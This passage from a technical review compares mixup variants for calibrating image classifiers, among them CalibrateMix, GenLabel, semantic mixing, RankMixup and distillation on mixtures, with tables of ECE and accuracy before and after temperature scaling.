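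| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 14.33% → 1.82% | 5.77% → 2.58% | 5.34% → 3.07% | 2.23% → 1.11% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Accuracy | 65.7% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ECE | 4.03% → 1.62% | 5.49% → 1.93% | 6.56% → 2.11% | 3.04% → 1.06% |

After temperature scaling, models trained with mixup or manifold mixup were worse calibrated than ordinarily trained models on all three datasets, consistent with Wang and colleagues' results. Similarity-based weighting was the only mixup variant in the comparison that gave better calibration than ordinary training on all three. RegMixup and the method that recovers one-hot training from pairs of mixtures did not, although RegMixup had the lowest recalibrated ECE on Tiny-ImageNet, at 0.84%.

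The remaining tests did not use temperature scaling. On corrupted images, similarity-based weights cut mixup's ECE from 14.3% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 17.7% to 9.9% on CIFAR-100-C, and raised accuracy by almost two points on each. On ImageNet, the ECE of a small vision transformer fell from 5.8% to 3.9%, while that of a ResNet-50 fell only from 1.8% to 1.5%. Both networks were slightly less accurate than with plain mixup. One pass through CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 took 28 seconds instead of 17, because the method must compare features before mixing.

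### Partners chosen by difficulty

*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) chooses mixup partners for semi-supervised learning, where most training images have no label. The network trains on these images using its own predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels. Two common methods, FixMatch and FlexMatch, accept only confident pseudo-labels, but confidence is a poor filter when the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 65% of their predictions with confidence above 0.9 were right, and more than 13% of the pseudo-labels used in training were wrong. Random mixup can combine two images whose pseudo-labels are both wrong.

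CalibrateMix controls the pairing as follows.

1. For each image, compute the margin, which is the logit of its label or pseudo-label minus the largest other logit. Logits of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" give an image labelled "cat" a margin of 4.
2. Average the margin over the course of training. Images above the batch's median count as easy, the others as hard. Park and Caragea had used a similar split for language models in 2022.
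3. Mix easy labelled images with hard pseudo-labelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy pseudo-labelled ones.
4. Choose each partner at random from the 5% of candidates least similar to the image.

Every mixture then contains one label that a person provided. The network also trains on the unmixed images.

Rahman and colleagues compared CalibrateMix with random mixup in three semi-supervised methods on ten combinations of dataset and number of labels. CalibrateMix had the lower ECE in 26 of the 30 cases and the lower error in 23. With FixMatch and 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, it lowered the ECE from 14.8% to 12.7% but raised the error from 27.2% to 28.3%. They report no results after temperature scaling.

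CalibrateMix pairs dissimilar examples, while similarity-based weighting mixes such pairs only weakly. The evidence for CalibrateMix's dissimilarity rule is thin. With SoftMatch, another semi-supervised method, and four labels per class on CIFAR-100, leaving the rule out raised the ECE only from 23.1% to 23.3%. On STL-10, the ECE rose from 12.4% to 16.8%, but that figure had a standard deviation of 4.0 points over three runs.

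Combining labelled with pseudo-labelled images appears to matter more. When Rahman and colleagues also mixed images within each group, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 30.6%, higher than the 26.4% of SoftMatch without mixup. Part of the remaining calibration error is overconfidence. With SoftMatch and 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, adding label smoothing to CalibrateMix lowered the ECE from 13.9% to 6.3%, and label smoothing alone gave 7.9%.

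### Relabelling the mixtures

Sohn and colleagues leave the pairing and blending unchanged and replace only the label. Their method, GenLabel, first fits a probability density $\hat p_c$ to the training inputs of each class, for instance a bell curve with that class's mean and covariance. A mixture $\tilde x$ then gets the label

$$\tilde y_c = \frac{\hat p_c(\tilde x)}{\sum_k \hat p_k(\tilde x)}.$$

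If the classes are equally common and the densities are exact, this is the true probability of each class at that point. In the earlier example with bell curves around 0 and 1, GenLabel would label the mixture at 0.3 with this probability (0.04 or 0.45 for class B, depending on the spread) instead of the mixing weight. When manifold intrusion occurs, GenLabel assigns the mixture to the class it has landed in, so the mixture remains useful for training. Earlier remedies avoided or discarded such mixtures.

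Sohn and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model, mixing labels in the same proportions as the examples puts the decision boundary closer to the training examples than necessary, even if no mixture lands among real examples with a different label. They list five public datasets on which mixup was 7.6 to 12.4 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. They report that GenLabel improved mixup's accuracy and resistance to adversarial attack in tests on 109 datasets with few features.

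These benefits don't imply better calibration on photographs. When classes are well separated, GenLabel's labels are almost one-hot. With 20 independent features like the one in the example, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the mixture with 30% of B would give B a probability of about $10^{-28}$. The label would be correct, but it would no longer discourage high confidence, so overconfidence could return. Fitting a reliable density to thousands of pixels is also much harder than fitting one to 20 features.

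### Generating the images in between

Luo and colleagues' semantic mixing replaces the double exposure of a cat and a dog with a picture of one animal that looks partly like each. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, guided here by a mixed class label such as 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". Starting from the same noise and varying the label weights produces a series of images with a similar layout, in which a cat gradually turns into a dog.

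Because the change is often abrupt, Luo and colleagues estimate new labels with CLIP, a network trained on images with text descriptions. Let $E$ be CLIP's features for the generated image, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the prototypes (typical features) of the two classes. The image's position between the prototypes is

$$\lambda_E = \frac{(E-P_j)\cdot(P_i-P_j)}{\lVert P_i-P_j\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 at the prototype of class $i$ and 0 at that of class $j$. The new label gives class $i$ the probability

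$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\lambda_E-1/2)}}.$$

The scale $s$ determines how sharp the labels are. It was 4 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100, so an image at the prototype of its class gets a label of 0.88 or 0.76, respectively. Because $s$ was chosen on held-out images, it partly corrects the classifier's confidence, as a fitted temperature does. Before temperature scaling, the ECE rose considerably when $s$ was too large or too small, but after scaling it was low at every value tried.

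The network also trains with two losses, cross-entropy on ordinary images and squared error on generated ones. Two generated images can look so alike that the network must give them similar outputs, even though their labels differ. Under cross-entropy, a small miss would raise the loss about five times as much at a label of 0.95 as at 0.55, so the network would fit the sharper label, 0.95, more closely. Squared error weights the two misses equally.

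On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, semantic mixing had an ECE of 1.3% both before and after temperature scaling. Scaling reduced the ECE from 8.7% to 2.1% for mixup and from 13.6% to 2.9% for ordinary training. Accuracy was 78.8% with semantic mixing, 78.5% with mixup and 77.8% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the ECE after scaling was 0.5% for semantic mixing, 1.4% for mixup and 1.0% for ordinary training.

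The comparison also favors semantic mixing in other ways. It adds about 160,000 generated images to the 50,000 in each CIFAR dataset, and CLIP's labels draw on a great deal of outside data. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from mixup's 75.8% to 79.9%, but the extra data may have contributed as much to this gain as the mixing did. Even when Luo and colleagues kept the amount of training data per epoch the same as for ordinary training, the recalibrated ECE on CIFAR-10 was only 0.4%.

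### Requiring only the right order

RankMixup, which Noh and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the mixing weight to estimate how difficult an example is relative to others. It adds a ranking loss that trains the network to be less confident on a mixture than on an unmixed image, and less confident on an even mixture than on an uneven one. Confidence doesn't have to equal the mixing weight. For mixtures with weights of 0.9 and 0.6, confidences of 0.95 and 0.9 are in the right order, and so are 0.8 and 0.5. The method therefore assumes much less about the mixed labels, but the ranking doesn't determine how confident the network should be.

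Published figures for RankMixup before temperature scaling vary greatly. Luo and colleagues take many of their comparison figures from Noh and colleagues, while *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* contains new runs with the official code. For a ResNet-101, the ECEs before and after scaling are:

| Dataset | Mixup, Luo's table | RankMixup, Luo's table | Mixup, new runs | RankMixup, new runs |
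|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.87% → 1.18% | 3.24% → 0.65% | 2.20% → 1.47% | 2.87% → 0.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.92% → 3.69% | 3.49% → 1.10% | 5.77% → 2.58% | 11.69% → 2.12% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2.41% → 1.97% | 1.57% → 1.57% | 5.49% → 1.93% | 13.85% → 1.48% |

Before scaling, whether RankMixup was better or worse calibrated than mixup depends on which of the two sets of figures is used. After scaling, it was better calibrated than mixup in all six comparisons. It was less accurate in all six, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. RankMixup was also better calibrated than ordinary training after scaling on every dataset in Luo's table, but only on Tiny-ImageNet in the new runs. It was the slowest method in the new runs, taking 78 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, compared with 17 for mixup.

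### Worst-case shifts of the mixtures

Distributionally robust mixup replaces the average loss on the mixtures with the worst average loss on slightly altered mixtures. If $P_{\text{mix}}$ is the distribution of the mixtures, the network minimizes

$$\max_{Q:\;W(Q,\,P_{\text{mix}})\,\le\,\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],$$

where $W$ is again a Wasserstein distance and $\rho$ limits how far the mixtures may move. For small $\rho$, this is roughly the same as adding a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input, which strengthens an effect that mixup already has. The method addresses the trade-off described earlier between calibration and robustness to corrupted images.

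### Letting another network label the mixtures

In the knowledge distillation experiments of *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, a small network (the student) trains on mixtures. A larger network (the teacher), trained only on ordinary images, receives each mixture, and its output replaces the mixed label. In the CIFAR experiments, the student never trains on the true labels or the mixing weights.

The table compares distillation on ordinary images with distillation on mixtures for CIFAR-100. Both use a temperature of 2 during training to soften the outputs of the teacher and student networks. The students were not recalibrated afterwards.

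| Teacher | Student's accuracy, ordinary → mixtures | Student's confidence, ordinary → mixtures | Student's ECE, ordinary → mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.8% → 86.3% | 86.4% → 87.5% | 4.0% → 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8% → 85.8% | 87.4% → 88.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.0% → 84.1% | 88.0% → 88.9% | 6.1% → 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.6% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.5% | 3.1% → 3.6% |

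With three of the four teachers, the ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did, whereas mixup usually lowers the ECE by lowering confidence. The fourth teacher, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and its student were both underconfident, so the rise in accuracy widened the gap between accuracy and confidence.

The teachers' labels differ greatly from mixed labels. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* measures this by comparing a network's output on a mixture with the weighted average of its outputs on the two original images. For even mixtures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 3.65 for ConvNeXt-Large and about 0.5 lower for its student, so the student was closer to linear than its teacher but still far from linear.

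The paper's claim that distillation on mixtures cuts miscalibration tenfold is unreliable because it depends on an impossible ECE. The paper reports 10.7% for the ordinary student on CIFAR-10, which had an accuracy of 96.4% and an average confidence of 98.6%. Wrong predictions can add at most 3.6 points to the ECE, and confidence below 100% can add at most 1.4, so the ECE can't exceed about 5%. The ECE of 4.8% reported for mixup without a teacher on CIFAR-100 is also impossible, because confidence was 10 points above accuracy and the ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

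### Better labels or milder mixing

A variant that mixes less strongly will often improve on strong mixup, whatever else it changes. The ResNet-34 results in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* help separate the two effects, because they include plain mixup at several strengths. None of these networks had temperature scaling:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
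|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3.7% | 73.5% | 13.0% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 12.3% | 78.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.5 | 95.7% | 6.9% | 77.1% | 8.1% |
| Mixup, α = 0.1 | 95.4% | 2.0% | 76.0% | 3.1% |
| Similarity-based weights, σ = 0.2 | 96.3% | 1.8% | 78.1% | 2.7% |

Milder mixing alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement in ECE over mixup at α = 1. Weak mixup loses part of the accuracy gained from strong mixing, while the similarity-based version keeps it, presumably because it still mixes similar images strongly. The similarity-based version's advantage after temperature scaling can't come from the general level of confidence, but it may come partly from milder mixing between classes, which was enough to give plain mixup an advantage in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results.

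The best evidence for better labels comes from Luo and colleagues, who varied the images, labels and loss separately on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50:

| Added images | Their labels | Loss on them | ECE before → after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel blends | Mixing weight | Cross-entropy | 8.68% → 2.14% |
| Pixel blends | Mixing weight | Squared error | 2.49% → 2.49% |
| Generated, single class | One-hot | Squared error | 10.84% → 2.48% |
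| Generated, in between | Generator's mixing ratio | Squared error | 5.20% → 3.33% |
| Generated, in between | Estimated with CLIP | Cross-entropy | 2.47% → 2.47% |
| Generated, in between | Estimated with CLIP | Squared error | 1.29% → 1.29% |

Changing the loss on pixel blends reduced the ECE from 8.68% to 2.49% before scaling but gave no advantage after it, so the change only improved the overall level of confidence. Labelling the realistic generated images with CLIP's estimates instead of the mixing ratio reduced the ECE after scaling from 3.33% to 1.29%, with the same kind of images and the same loss. Training on realistic images with ratio labels gave a higher ECE after scaling than training on ordinary pixel blends. The gain from realistic images therefore depended on labels that matched what the images showed.
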